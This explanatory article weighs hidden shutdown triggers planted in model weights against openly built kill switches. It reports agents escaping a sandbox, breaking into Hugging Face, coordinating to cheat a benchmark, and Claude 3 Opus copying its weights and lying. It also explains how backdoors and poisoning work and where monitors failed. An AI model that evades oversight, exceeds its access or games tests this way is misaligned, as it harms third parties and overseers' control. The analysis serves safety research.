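# Hidden shutdown triggers planted in AI models in case they escape

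## What developers can and cannot do once a model has escaped

A hidden shutdown trigger is a secret command that an AI company trains into a model before release, so that the model stops working if it reads the command. Some researchers propose such triggers as a way to stop a model that is running somewhere its makers cannot reach. Others would rather build stops openly into the things a model depends on. The two sides disagree about whether a trigger can stay hidden from the model, whether it would survive, whether the signal would reach the model, and who else might find the trigger. Judging these questions requires knowing what a company can still do after it loses control of a model, which depends heavily on where the model is running.

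### Weights and access

A large language model is stored as a very large file of numbers, called weights. Training adjusts the weights in many small steps until the model's outputs come close to what its developers want. To run the model, a computer loads the weights into memory and combines them with a numerical version of the text so far to calculate the next fragment of text. Anyone who has the file can run the model, copy it, or alter it with further training. Copying leaves the original file in place, so a company may not notice that its weights have been taken.

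Someone with white-box access to a model can read and change its weights and internal workings, while someone with black-box access, such as an ordinary customer using a chat window, can only send it inputs and see what it does. A developer normally has white-box access and also owns or rents the machines the model runs on. These advantages are separate, because a model can escape to machines the developer doesn't control while the developer's own copy of the weights remains untouched.

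An agent is a model inside a program that lets it act. The model writes a command, the program runs it on a computer, and the result goes back to the model as text. That computer need not be the one that holds the model's weights, so an agent can damage distant systems while the model itself remains in its developer's data centre.

### Three kinds of escape

A model has escaped when it runs, or acts, beyond the control of those responsible for it. That covers three quite different situations.

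The mildest case is misbehaviour on the developer's own servers, such as an agent reading files it should leave alone or making itself an administrator. The model and the damage are both on the company's premises, so the company can examine the model, retrain it, or switch it off.

In an outside break-in, the agent has entered other people's systems, but its weights still run on the developer's hardware. The victim sees hostile commands and can block them, but cannot shut down the model sending them. The developer can shut it down, provided it knows that its model is responsible.

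In the strongest form of escape, a copy of the model's weights runs on machines the developer does not control. A thief or the model itself might have put it there. Fortune (2026) describes a test in which Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus copied what it believed were its own weights to another server, then lied about it to researchers posing as its developers.

| What the developer can do | In-house misbehaviour | Outside break-in | Escaped copy |
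|---|---|---|---|
| Read the model's internals | Yes | Yes | Only in its own copy |
| Retrain the model | Yes | Yes | Only its own copy |
| Cut the power | Yes | Yes, though programs left on the victim's machines may keep running | No, unless the machine's owner helps |
| Revoke credentials | Yes | Its own; the victim must revoke the rest | Its own, which the copy may no longer need |
| Send inputs | Yes | Yes | Only through something the copy happens to read |

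After an escape, the developer still has the original model, which was identical to the escaped copy at the moment of copying. The developer can study the original to learn how the copy is likely to respond to a given message. But retraining the original does not change the copy, and whoever runs the copy now has white-box access to it and may change it. The developer also has less access to the copy than a customer would, because the developer can send inputs but does not see the replies.

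### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI models got out of a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The models were taking ExploitGym, a test of hacking skill in which an agent must exploit a software flaw to retrieve a hidden string. OpenAI gave its main account on August 26, in a post and a longer report. According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, an unreleased research model carried out most of the escape and break-in, and GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already publicly available, did the rest. OpenAI had reduced both models' safeguards to measure the most they could do.

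The agents worked in sandboxes, which are isolated virtual computers, with no direct route to the internet. But they could reach Artifactory, an internal store of software packages that could fetch new packages from outside. On July 8 agents exploited a previously unknown flaw in Artifactory and got onto the internet. They also began leaving one another messages in its folder names. Many of the agents were stuck on their tasks, so they looked for ways to cheat. No OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks the agents discussed in their messages were among those 198.

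On July 10 an agent found 14 working Hugging Face credentials exposed in a public dataset and shared them. The next day agents uploaded a dataset designed to expose secrets stored on Hugging Face's servers when the servers opened it. By that afternoon the agents were running commands on those servers. By July 13 they had executed code on 41 of the servers, taken full control of at least one machine and downloaded four private code repositories. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) spent six days on OpenAI's premises reviewing the records for *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. They counted roughly 1,200 agents on the message board, about 700 of which joined the attack.

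Hugging Face noticed the break-in before OpenAI did and disclosed it on July 16, but it did not know which model was behind it, as Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* recounts. On July 17, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a worried customer to ask whether the intruder had touched OpenAI's data. OpenAI's own alarm went off on July 19, eleven days after the agents had reached the internet and eight days after they had entered Hugging Face's servers. That alarm was triggered by a separate attack by agents on OpenAI's internal network. OpenAI's staff connected the two attacks on July 20 and told the public on July 21.

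OpenAI had earlier chances to intervene. In late May, an internal team saw an agent using the internet without permission. On June 27, a monitoring tool flagged suspicious traffic, responders traced it to an ExploitGym run, and on-call staff advised that stopping the run was unnecessary. After a second alert on July 5, OpenAI took Artifactory offline and rebuilt it, then resumed the tests on July 7. US congressman Casar pressed the company on both alerts in a follow-up letter. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) concedes that some early signals should have led to a quicker response. It adds that the company's current system for monitoring models' written reasoning would have paged the security team more than a day before the breach. OpenAI had monitors of this kind at the time but did not run them on these tests.

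Once responders decided to act, they had many ways to stop the models, all of which worked because OpenAI controlled the machines. The July 19 alert came at 12:03 UTC, and responders began stopping the runs at 17:37. In those five and a half hours, agents read 956 secrets from OpenAI's cloud credential store and took full control of one of its host machines. Over the following hours and days, staff deleted 22 administrator accounts that the models had created, disabled 311 message-board repositories and cut the sandboxes' outbound connections. By July 23 they had shut down the research model's whole family and thought they had locked away all the weights, but another saved version turned up on July 29. In an update to its first public notice, OpenAI (2026) described the research model as "deactivated, encrypted, and restricted" from research access.

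The attack on Hugging Face had already died down a week earlier, because many of the agents' runs had ended and the agents had found little that helped them cheat. Wijk and colleagues found that the runs that had ended by the morning of July 12 included those of every central coordinator they could identify. An agent on its developer's hardware stops when its run ends, but what it leaves behind can last longer. The agents had planted a script on Hugging Face's servers that checked for new commands every five seconds. On July 19, agents running a different OpenAI model found key material left over from the earlier activity and used it to make themselves administrators of Artifactory.

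OpenAI's August accounts mention no transfer of weights out of the company, but they never state that none took place. They report that agents held administrator rights over a research cluster and had many credentials. The technical report does not discuss whether these could have given the agents access to the storage where the weights were kept. In a September update, relayed in Newsroom America's *OpenAI Says Misaligned Models Breached Third Parties, Notifies Dozens* (2026), OpenAI said that agents in its research environment had also sent training and evaluation data out through third-party services. Wijk and colleagues cannot determine whether any weights left, because the extent of the security compromise was outside their remit. The blog post *…but have the weights left the server?* argues that OpenAI should have to demonstrate that no copy got out, though it grants that probably none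 did.

The evidence suggests that the agents did not copy themselves to another machine, though it is fair to ask, since OpenAI took eleven days to notice the incident. The agents were trying to fool a test scorer, and a second copy of themselves would not obviously have helped. The largest file size given in the technical report is 731 megabytes, whereas the weights of a large model commonly take up hundreds of gigabytes. Fortune wrote at the time that a model copying itself to another machine would be a bigger loss of control, and that in this case OpenAI could still identify the model and control its access. The agents broke into an outside system and misbehaved in-house before and after the break-in. The incident prompted lawmakers to work on a bill, the AI Kill Switch Act, which was still in committee in early September, according to The Next Web (2026).

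### What a planted trigger would change

Suppose instead that the research model's weights had ended up on rented servers abroad. Deleting accounts, cutting connections and locking storage at OpenAI would not have affected that copy. The company could have asked the servers' owner for help, if it knew who that was. Otherwise, it could have influenced the copy only through its inputs. A copy that does anything useful has to read inputs such as web pages, emails and replies from online services, and its former developer can put text in some of these. But a model can ignore a plain request to stop. A trigger planted before the escape is supposed to make the model shut down when it reads a particular input.

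The technique comes from computer security. A backdoor is behaviour that someone deliberately puts into a model and that stays dormant until a particular input, called the trigger, appears. For example, the makers of a small model that answers cooking questions could train it on many thousands of ordinary questions and answers, mixed with a few hundred questions that contain the words "copper lantern eleven", each paired with a blank answer. Training adjusts the model's weights to fit both sets, so the finished model explains how to poach an egg when asked but returns nothing if the question includes those three words. A user who never types them has no reason to suspect anything, and there is no separate line of code to find because the backdoor is stored in the same weights as the cooking knowledge.

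A shutdown trigger is an input that activates a backdoor planted by a model's own developers to make the model stop working. If an agent gives a blank answer, the surrounding program receives no next command to execute.

The key is the secret information needed to produce a working trigger. In the cooking model, the phrase is both trigger and key, so anyone who sees it used once can use it again. In more elaborate designs, the key is a secret number from which the developers calculate triggers. This is meant to prevent someone who sees one trigger from making another.

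People also call such devices kill switches, which can be internal or external. An internal kill switch is built into the model or into the system that serves it to users. An external one acts only through what the model reads or encounters in its surroundings, such as a website notice telling AI agents to halt. How often models obey such notices has to be measured by experiment. When someone copies an escaped model's weights, a switch in the serving software stays behind because the new host runs its own software, but a backdoor in the weights is copied with them and remains at least until somebody alters them.

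A stop signal has to reach the model (delivery), and the model has to stop after reading it (compliance). A shutdown trigger is meant to guarantee compliance but does not help with delivery. The trigger also halts only the run in which it appears and leaves the weights unchanged, so the developer would have to deliver it to every running copy.

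## The case for planting a secret shutdown trigger

Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist at the University of Texas at Austin, described a hidden shutdown trigger in a talk at a UK AI Security Institute workshop in October 2025. In the written version, *Theory and AI Alignment*, Aaronson imagines that if a model started killing people, its makers would give it the secret instruction ROSEBUD456 and it would shut itself off. They would scramble this behaviour into the model's weights so thoroughly that the model could not find the instruction there "in less than astronomical time".

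### Why the trigger has to be secret

Aaronson first proposed the idea in 2022, while on leave at OpenAI, in *My AI Safety Lecture for UT Effective Altruism*. The lecture starts from the standard objection to off switches. A very capable model whose goals conflict with being shut down would expect the attempt, and could disable the switch or copy itself to other machines first. In a 2023 interview with Daniel Filan, who hosts a podcast on AI safety research, Aaronson added that such a model might talk people out of using the switch.

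A hidden trigger addresses the first two problems. A model cannot easily disable a trigger it cannot find, and every copy of the weights carries the trigger. Persuasion remains a problem because a person still has to decide to send the signal.

Aaronson took the idea from a 2022 paper by Shafi Goldwasser, Vinod Vaikuntanathan and two other cryptographers. They proved, under standard cryptographic assumptions, that someone who trains certain simple networks can plant a backdoor that nobody can detect in practice, even with access to all the weights. Some readers took this as bad news because a dishonest supplier could sell a rigged model. Aaronson proposed to put the result to good use by having developers plant such backdoors in their own models.

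A trigger could still hinder a model that suspects it carries one and can rewrite its own weights. Aaronson reasoned in 2022 that if the model did not know where the trigger was, it would have to recreate itself from scratch to remove it. That could destroy other behaviours it wants to keep but does not fully understand. It could instead train a second model without the trigger, but it would then have to make sure that the second model shared its goals, a problem human developers have not solved either. Aaronson told Filan only that this would give the model "a non-trivial job", and he has since stressed that a trigger may be removable even if nobody can detect it.

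The same reasoning applies to human thieves. In the interview, Aaronson considers a company that has all of a model's weights and wants to use the model for something harmful without it being shut down. The company may know that the original developers planted something, but not what to look for.

### A definition of a backdoor

Alan Chen's essay *Backdoors might be good for AI safety* (2024) arrives at a similar proposal and defines a backdoor more exactly. Write f(x; θ) for the output that a model with weights θ gives on input x. The developers have trained the model on a dataset D, made up of inputs paired with the right outputs. They now choose a second dataset, D′, which pairs other inputs with whatever outputs they like. A backdoor for D′ exists if there are new weights θ′ such that

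f(x; θ′) = y for every pair (x, y) in D or D′.

In other words, some setting of the weights gets all the ordinary examples right and also does what the developers want on the special ones. Chen's example of D′ has a single pair. The input is "SolidGoldMagikarp", a string that rarely appears in ordinary writing, and the output is "sys.exit(0)", a Python command that ends the running program. The model would write the command, and the surrounding program would execute it.

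The definition helps explain why the trigger should be rare. If D already contained "SolidGoldMagikarp" with some ordinary reply, no weights could fit both datasets, because the same input would need two different outputs. Chen therefore recommends building D′ from extremely rare inputs, which for a language model means unusual tokens (tokens are the words and word fragments it reads and writes).

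However, the definition covers only inputs in D or D′, and a model in use mostly reads text in neither. An escaped agent might meet the trigger halfway down a long web page that the agent's makers have never seen. To prepare it for that, they would have to train it on the trigger in many contexts and hope that it generalises. The definition also does not require the backdoor to be hard to find or its trigger to be hard to reuse, so the cooking model in the previous section satisfies it.

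Chen mentions adversarial examples as an alternative that needs no planting. An adversarial example is an ordinary input with a small change, chosen so that the model gives an output it otherwise would not. Formally, the developers look for a change δ(x) to the input x, no larger than some limit ε, such that f(x + δ(x); θ) = y, where y is the output they want and the model's weights θ stay fixed. A developer that had planted nothing could use its own copy of an escaped model to search for an input that makes the model write the shutdown command. Chen suspects that finding such inputs is easier than planting a backdoor, since planting one generally requires influence over the training.

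### How a trigger is trained in

Planting a trigger takes little more than ordinary training. As with the cooking model, the developers mix ordinary examples with triggered ones. They can make the triggered ones by copying some ordinary inputs, inserting the trigger, and replacing the answers with the response they want. After training, they test the model with and without the trigger.

Training works by reducing a number called the loss, which measures how far the model's output is from the wanted output. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor4Good*, a study of benign uses of backdoors, write the total to be reduced as

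average loss on ordinary examples + λ × average loss on triggered examples.

The developers choose λ, which sets how much the triggered examples count in training. Suppose the training data contain the same question twice, once without the trigger and with a proper answer, and once with the trigger and a blank answer. A model that always answers does badly on the triggered copy, and one that always stays silent does badly on the plain copy. To do well on both, the model has to answer normally when the trigger is absent and stay silent when it is present.

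Li and colleagues tried this on four open models with between 7 and 13 billion weights. They planted four behaviours in each model: refusing harmful requests, adopting a style, unlocking restricted answers and stating a fixed identity. Each behaviour took only 200 plain and 200 triggered examples, and between two and just over four minutes of training on one graphics processor. The trigger worked at least 94% of the time in fifteen of the sixteen combinations of model and behaviour, and 82% of the time in the other. Without the trigger, the planted behaviour appeared in at most 4% of tests.

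None of the four behaviours was a shutdown, though refusing to help comes close. More importantly, Li and colleagues put their triggers in the system prompt, the text an operator places before a conversation to instruct the model. Whoever runs an escaped copy writes that text, so the original developers would have to put their trigger in something else the model reads. The experiment does not show how well a trigger would work there.

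Li and colleagues also report that the models' general abilities changed only marginally. But in their figures, Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy at judging whether a sentence is positive or negative ranged from 72% to 86%, depending on which behaviour they had planted. A developer would want to check for side effects like this before release.

A developer can make it very unlikely that a trigger will turn up by chance and interrupt ordinary users. OpenAI's GPT models have a vocabulary of about 100,000 tokens, according to Aaronson's 2022 lecture. A developer who picks five tokens at random is therefore choosing from 100,000⁵, or 10²⁵, possible sequences. The chosen sequence would have about a one in ten billion chance of appearing in a quadrillion (10¹⁵) tokens of random text. Real text is not random, but a sequence of five unrelated tokens is unlikely to appear in it either, at least until somebody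 publishes the trigger.

Filan suggested a subtler kind of trigger, based on Aaronson's work on watermarks. Aaronson had designed a way to choose a model's words using a secret key, so that the text reads normally but gets an unusually high score on a test that only the key holder can run. Under Filan's proposal, the model would shut down whenever it read text with a high score. The developers could then use a different innocent-looking paragraph as the trigger each time. Aaronson liked the idea but did not know how to build the scoring into a model's weights, because the watermark works as a separate program wrapped around the model.

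### What the poisoning study shows about cost

The best evidence on how little training a trigger needs comes from research on attackers who "poison" a model by slipping documents into its training text to teach it something its developers do not want. Researchers had assumed that an attacker must control a certain percentage of the text, which would make large models very hard to poison. In October 2025, a team from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities published what was then the largest test of that assumption, *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues).

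The researchers trained models from scratch in four sizes, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion weights. They normally used about 20 tokens of text per weight, so the largest models read 260 billion tokens. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each model's text. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double the usual amount of text, and ran each combination three times, for 72 models in all.

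According to Anthropic's own account of the study, each poisoned document began with up to 1,000 characters from a real document. The trigger, the word "SUDO" in angle brackets, came next, followed by 400 to 900 random tokens. A model trained on enough of these documents should learn that gibberish follows the trigger.

To test this, the team gave the models 300 ordinary passages to continue, with and without the trigger at the end. They measured each continuation's perplexity, or how unpredictable its words are. Even a rise of 50 indicates visibly broken text. With 250 poisoned documents, the trigger raised perplexity by more than 200 in models of every size, but the models wrote normally without it. With 100 documents, the attack failed.

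Those 250 documents came to about 420,000 tokens, which was 0.00016% of the largest model's training data and 0.0035% of the smallest model's. The attack worked about equally well on both even though the share differed more than twentyfold, so its success depended on the number of poisoned documents rather than their percentage of the data.

Souly and colleagues found the same pattern when they trained a trigger into finished chat models. They taught one, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, to comply with harmful requests only when a trigger followed them. Increasing the number of ordinary examples from 1,000 to 100,000 barely changed how many poisoned examples they needed. The models also mostly ignored phrases that resembled the trigger. This matters for a shutdown trigger because a trained model doesn't check for an exact match, as a password checker does, and could in principle shut down in response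 to a similar phrase.

Planting a trigger is easier for a developer than for an attacker, because the developer can add as many documents as it likes at any stage of training. The exact figure of 250 documents therefore matters less to the developer than the implication that a trigger can take up a tiny part of training and barely affect the model's ordinary work. The cost is negligible compared with that of training a large model.

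The result may not apply to today's leading models. They have far more than 13 billion weights, and Anthropic points out that gibberish is easier to plant than many other behaviours. The team also didn't test whether a trigger planted this early would last through the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant. A developer could avoid this problem by planting the trigger after that training, as Li and colleagues did.

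Companies seem to be focusing on other kinds of emergency stops. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) surveys those that OpenAI, Anthropic and others were working on in September, and none of them is a planted trigger.

### What a trigger could set off

The developers also have to decide what the model should do when it reads the trigger. The options differ in how much they need from the machine running the escaped copy.

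| Response | Effect | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Silence | The agent's program receives no next command | The new host can start another run |
| Gibberish | The program receives text it cannot use | The new host can start another run |
| A command that ends the process | The program shuts itself down | The program may refuse the command or run it somewhere harmless |
| A report home | People learn whose model it is, and perhaps where it is | The model keeps running |
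| A safe mode | The model takes instructions from whoever sent the trigger | A thief who gets the key gets control |

Making a model go silent or produce gibberish requires the least from its host, because neither response relies on the host to execute anything. Anthropic warns that attackers could put a gibberish trigger on certain websites, making models unusable when they fetch text from those sites. Supporters of shutdown triggers want roughly the same effect on an escaped model.

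Chen's exit command could do more, because it might close the agent's program. But "sys.exit(0)" ends only the Python program that executes it, and many agents run their commands in a separate process or on a different computer from the one that holds the weights. In those cases, the command would end only the process that ran it, and the model could start another. A new host could also write software to block such commands.

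Chen also suggests that if a trigger can make a model run code, the code could be a safety test, such as a check for lies that runs every time the model produces an answer. This would suit a model still under its developers' supervision better than an escaped copy, because a stranger's machine may not have the testing software.

An escaped model could report home simply by naming its developer. In Li and colleagues' experiment, a secret phrase made each of the four models state a fixed identity in every test, and none did so without it. Such a phrase might have helped in July 2026, when Hugging Face could see an intruder's commands but did not know whose model was sending them. If the intruding agents had read the phrase in Hugging Face's files, their next commands might have contained OpenAI's name. Sending a message directly to the developer would also require the host's software to execute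 the command and allow the connection.

Aaronson's 2022 lecture suggests a safe mode, in which the model obeys whoever used the trigger, as an alternative to switching it off. If everything goes well, this is the most useful response, because the developers could question the model or order it to repair any damage it had done. It is also the most dangerous response if someone steals the trigger, because the thief could command the model, whereas a trigger that silences the model would only let them interrupt it.

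*Password-Activated Shutdown Protocols for Misaligned Frontier Agents* (Williams and colleagues, December 2025) proposes designing AI agents to shut down when they receive a password.

### A trap that fires on conduct

All these triggers work like passwords, so somebody has to notice the escape and get the right text to the model. The model's own behaviour could be the trigger instead. Katz, Alon and colleagues (2026) did this in *Safeguarding Language Models via Self-Destruct Trapdoor* by altering a model's weights so that its arithmetic breaks down when it deals with harmful material.

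Their method, Self-Destruct, relies on the limited range of numbers a computer can store. In the format that many language models use, the largest possible number, which the researchers call Ω, is about 3.39 × 10³⁸. If a result exceeds this, the computer records it as infinity. Further calculations with infinity soon produce results that are not numbers, and these spread through the model. The model then cannot choose its next word, so it either stops with an error or prints the same symbol over and over, depending on the software.

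The trap is in an attention head, a part of the model that determines which earlier words matter for the current one by calculating two lists of numbers, a query and a key, and multiplying them together. Katz and colleagues recorded the numbers entering such a head while the model processed 500 harmless prompts and 260 harmful ones. They looked for patterns that were almost absent from the harmless set and picked the ones that were strongest in the harmful set.

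They then added a greatly magnified detector for those patterns to the weights that calculate the query and the key. On a harmless prompt, the detector adds almost nothing. On a harmful one, it pushes the query and the key to about √Ω each. The computer can store both numbers, but their product is about Ω, which makes the calculation overflow. The trap needs no extra computing time and no second model to watch the first.

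Katz and colleagues tested ten open models with 1 to 14 billion weights, using four collections of prompts meant to draw out harmful answers. On average across the four collections, the unaltered models gave harmful answers to between 11% and 45% of the prompts, compared with 2% to 12% for the models with the trap. Mistral-7B improved most, from 45% to 8%, whereas Llama-3.2-1B improved only from 16% to 12% and did worse with the trap on one collection.

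Some models had more false alarms than others. Falcon3-7B never refused an ordinary test question. But Qwen2.5-7B, which had refused none before, now failed to answer 19% of questions about everyday physical tasks and 22% of those about social situations. Its average accuracy over four tests fell from 80% to 75%. Few companies would sell a model that crashed on a fifth of some kinds of innocent questions, and a rare password avoids almost all false alarms.

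A major advantage of the trap is that nobody has to send it a signal. In the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI's alarm went off eleven days after its agents had reached the internet. A password would have been useless during that time because nobody at the company knew it was needed, while a trap that recognised hacking might have stopped the agents at once. It is unclear whether anyone can build a trap that reliable. Self-Destruct reacts to the model's internal state as the model reads a harmful request, usually before it has written anything. Katz and colleagues did not test it on an agent that receives an innocent task and decides by itself to break into a server or copy its own weights. Self-Destruct would also have to distinguish an escaped agent from one doing an authorised security test.

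The altered weights also prevented further training. When Katz and colleagues tried to train the models, the training failed at the first step, even on harmless text, because the calculations that update the weights broke down too. This hinders a thief who wants to adapt the model, but it also requires the developer to finish all its own training before altering the weights. Katz and colleagues acknowledge that someone who has the weights and knows about the method could undo it fairly easily.

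The researchers also made the trap respond to a passcode by replacing the harmful prompts with harmless ones that ended in a phrase such as "CRASH THE SYSTEM" or a random string of 12 to 20 characters. They intended the passcode for identifying a model, but it also works as a shutdown trigger, although it isn't concealed in the weights. The score is the share of prompts with the passcode that set off the trap minus the share without it that did, so a perfect score is 1. With the readable phrase, Gemma-2-2B scored 1 and Qwen2.5-3B scored 0.97. With random strings, Gemma scored nearly 1 and Qwen scored 0.95.

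## The case for building stops openly instead

A shutdown trigger works only if the model reads it and still responds to it. The alternative is to openly control what a model needs to run or act: chips, electricity, network connections, and the passwords and digital keys that let it into other systems. A model needs these regardless of what it reads or what its goals are. Retraining an escaped copy might remove its trigger, but the copy would still stop if its computer lost power.

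Stopping an AI system can be very simple when a company owns the servers. In Hall's *What even is an AI kill switch?*, Michael Vermeer, a scientist at the research organisation RAND, says, "You literally unplug a cable." Vermeer believes local stops like this could have been enough for the incidents so far, but calls stopping a system worldwide "an almost impossible thing to do".

Building stops openly also avoids the risks of secrecy. A hidden trigger is a deliberate weakness in the model, and it becomes dangerous if the wrong person finds it. Open controls don't have to be hidden from the model and can be public knowledge. Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji (2026), in *AI Kill Switches*, a guide from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), compare them to the emergency systems that halt a refinery or chemical plant when conditions become hazardous.

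No single control has to be reliable if there are several. *There may be powerful AI safety levers in the energy sector*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, makes this argument for adding controls on electricity to those on AI companies and chips. Smuggling can get round chip controls and off-grid generators can get round electricity controls, but a method that defeats one control may not defeat the others. Three stops that each failed one time in five would all fail together less than one time in a hundred if their failures were unrelated, though an escaped model might cause them to fail together.

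### Who holds each switch

Feldgoise and colleagues sort kill switches by level, from the physical equipment that runs a model to the software and communications that let it act. At each level, someone other than the developer may have technical control. *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI*, a Brown University white paper (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026), lists who could act at several of these levels. The table combines the two accounts and adds some examples.

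| Level | Who holds the switch | Narrow use | Broad use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | Data-centre operator | Disconnect one chip | Disconnect a whole cluster |
| Data centre | Its operator, or the power company | Shut down one customer's machines | Cut power to the building |
| Network | Internet providers and the exchanges that join their networks | Block one address | Cut the links between many addresses |
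| Credentials | Developer, cloud provider or whoever else issued them | Revoke one agent's access | Freeze a company's whole account |
| Serving software | Developer, or whoever else runs the model | End one run | Take the model offline for every user |

Broader shutdowns stop more unrelated work. Cutting power to a shared data centre stops every customer's work there, whereas revoking a credential may affect only one agent. Salesforce's MuleSoft division sells an "Agent Kill Switch" that, according to Axios, can halt a single request, session or agent, or in an emergency an entire company account, by blocking the credentials the agent needs.

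An order to block some users can cut off everyone if the company has no way to block only those users. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from using two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it suspended access for everyone, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026). The department lifted the controls later that month.

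No one can choose which switch to use until they know where the trouble is coming from. Feldgoise and colleagues say that officials would then need to find the least disruptive action that would work, reach the person who controls it, and check that it worked. The developer's own switches are of little use against an escaped copy, and the remaining ones belong to the copy's host and to the companies that supply the host's electricity and internet access.

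### Chips that need a licence

Most off switches require somebody to send a signal, but a chip that needs regular permission to work stops when that permission doesn't arrive. In 2024 the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, proposed AI chips of this kind, which would not run without a valid "operating license".

One way to build such a chip is to use digital signatures. A licensing body uses a secret number to sign a licence, which is a short message containing the chip's serial number and an expiry date. The chip holds a matching public number that lets it check signatures but not forge them. When the licence expires, the chip stops calculating until it receives a new one.

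The length of the licence determines how quickly this works. If the authorities refuse to renew a licence, the chip can keep running for up to the licence's full length, or half that on average if they decide at a random moment. A monthly licence could give an escaped model up to a month to copy itself elsewhere. Mark Nitzberg, who directs the Center for Human-Compatible AI at the University of California, Berkeley, suggested to Hall that each data-centre chip might have to receive a message every minute. That would stop an escaped model quickly, but a brief fault at the licensing body could then halt data centres everywhere.

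A licence has an important advantage over a planted trigger in that the model doesn't have to read anything. But the authorities have to know which chips the escaped copy is using, or withhold licences from every chip that might be running it.

The scheme also works only on chips that have the lock. Axios was still describing the CNAS idea as a proposal in September 2026. Versions of the technology exist, but CNAS says that they would need strengthening against sophisticated attempts to bypass them, and that countries would have to coordinate to put a lock on every cutting-edge AI chip. Meanwhile, an escaped copy could use chips without a lock. It would need far fewer than its developer used to train it, because running a model takes far less computing power than training it, as Colgan and colleagues point out.

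### Weights that need several keyholders

Another approach is to make the weights useless to anyone who lacks permission. Ordinary encryption does this only while the weights are in storage. A computer has to decrypt them to run the model, and whoever controls the computer can then copy them.

*An AGI kill switch with defined security properties*, an online forum post, proposes never decrypting a model's weights. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can match people at most intellectual work.) The developers would use fully homomorphic encryption, which allows calculations on encrypted numbers without decrypting them. The model would learn from encrypted text, receive encrypted questions and return encrypted answers. A thief who took the weights but not the key could not ask the model anything intelligible or read its replies.

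The developers would divide the key among n people so that any m of them could use it together. A standard method, which the cryptographer Adi Shamir published in 1979, hides the key K in a formula:

f(x) = K + a₁x + a₂x² + … + aₘ₋₁xᵐ⁻¹

The developers pick the numbers a₁, a₂ and so on at random, and give each keyholder the value of f at a different point. When m is 2, the formula describes a straight line that crosses the vertical axis at K. A line through one keyholder's point can cross the axis anywhere, so it takes two keyholders' points to fix the line and find the key. When m is larger, the formula describes a curve. In the full method, which does the arithmetic with remainders, any group of fewer than m keyholders learns nothing about K.

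Keyholders can shut the model down for good by destroying n − m + 1 shares, which leaves fewer than the m needed to run it. If any three of five people can run the model, three must destroy their shares to stop it. If running it takes four, two can stop it, but two careless people could also end it by losing their shares. The proposal also uses a technique called indistinguishability obfuscation to scramble the program that combines the shares, so that nobody ever sees the whole key.

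The post concedes that all this would take too much computing for the model to compete commercially with an ordinary one. Every question and answer would also have to pass through the keyholders, which would be far too slow for an agent that issues thousands of commands.

One commenter replied that the keyholders would be the weak point, because they have to read decrypted answers to notice misbehaviour, and a persuasive model could win them over. Another argued that a physical switch in the server room, with keys for several people, would do nearly the same job. The post's author answered that someone who steals a server with a physical switch gets a working model, while someone who steals encrypted weights gets nothing they can use. That is a real advantage against an escaped copy, but no company has an obvious reason to accept the drawbacks of encryption.

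### Emergency stops at AI companies

AI companies are building something more modest. After its agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI changed its emergency procedures. An AI monitor reads the agents' written reasoning and alerts staff when something looks dangerous. According to Axios, staff must then pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. On July 19, staff had taken five and a half hours to begin stopping the runs. They now no longer have to be sure that something is wrong before they act.

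OpenAI eventually wants "fully autonomous shutdown procedures for severe issues", which would not have to wait for a human. It also told two members of Congress that its engineers were developing "automated shutdown capabilities", according to Reuters' *OpenAI Building 'Automated Shutdown' Capabilities For AI Tools, Letter To Lawmakers Says* (2026).

These procedures depend on the monitor detecting the problem. For a report on its Claude Opus 4.6 model, Anthropic tested its monitoring on 40 simulated attacks, with ten trials of each. Axios reports that the monitoring missed 20 of the attacks in every trial and caught eight in every trial, which leaves 12 that it caught only sometimes. The attacks were designed to be difficult, and Anthropic has since replaced the model, but the results suggest that an automatic stop would often fail to start. A password trigger also depends on detection.

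Companies may also hesitate to use a switch that works. Vermeer told Hall that "the incentives are just not aligned", because shutting down a system costs a company money and lets competitors get ahead. Supporters of compulsory switches want governments to take that choice away from companies.

### Laws and official proposals

The main American proposal is the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), which Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced on July 23, two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face incident. The bill would require companies to "maintain a technical capability" for shutdown. Tom's Hardware's *Bipartisan bill would require kill switches on the most powerful AI models* lists three such capabilities: stopping the model from running, cutting off its users, and shutting it down completely.

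The bill would apply to models that cost more than $100 million in computing to train and earned at least $500 million in the previous year. Companies would have to report serious incidents to the Department of Homeland Security within 15 days. These include unintended conduct by a model that kills ten or more people or does at least $100 million of economic damage, sabotage of a lawful shutdown instruction, and a "loss-of-control scenario", which Reuters' *White House monitors OpenAI's 'rogue' AI incident, lawmakers propose 'kill switch'* (2026) describes as a risky action by a model, unintended by its developer.

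The department could order a company to slow down or shut down a model after consulting the Commerce Secretary and the Director of National Intelligence. A company without a working switch would face penalties of up to $2 million a day, and one that defied an emergency order would face up to $20 million a day.

None of the three listed capabilities involves planting anything in the weights, and a company would use all of them on servers it controls. A company cannot carry out an order for complete shutdown on a stranger's computer, however large the fine, even if the order seems to cover escaped copies. The department would have 90 days after the bill became law to write detailed rules, which could address escaped copies. A planted trigger might then help a company comply, but the published summaries do not suggest that the sponsors had one in mind.

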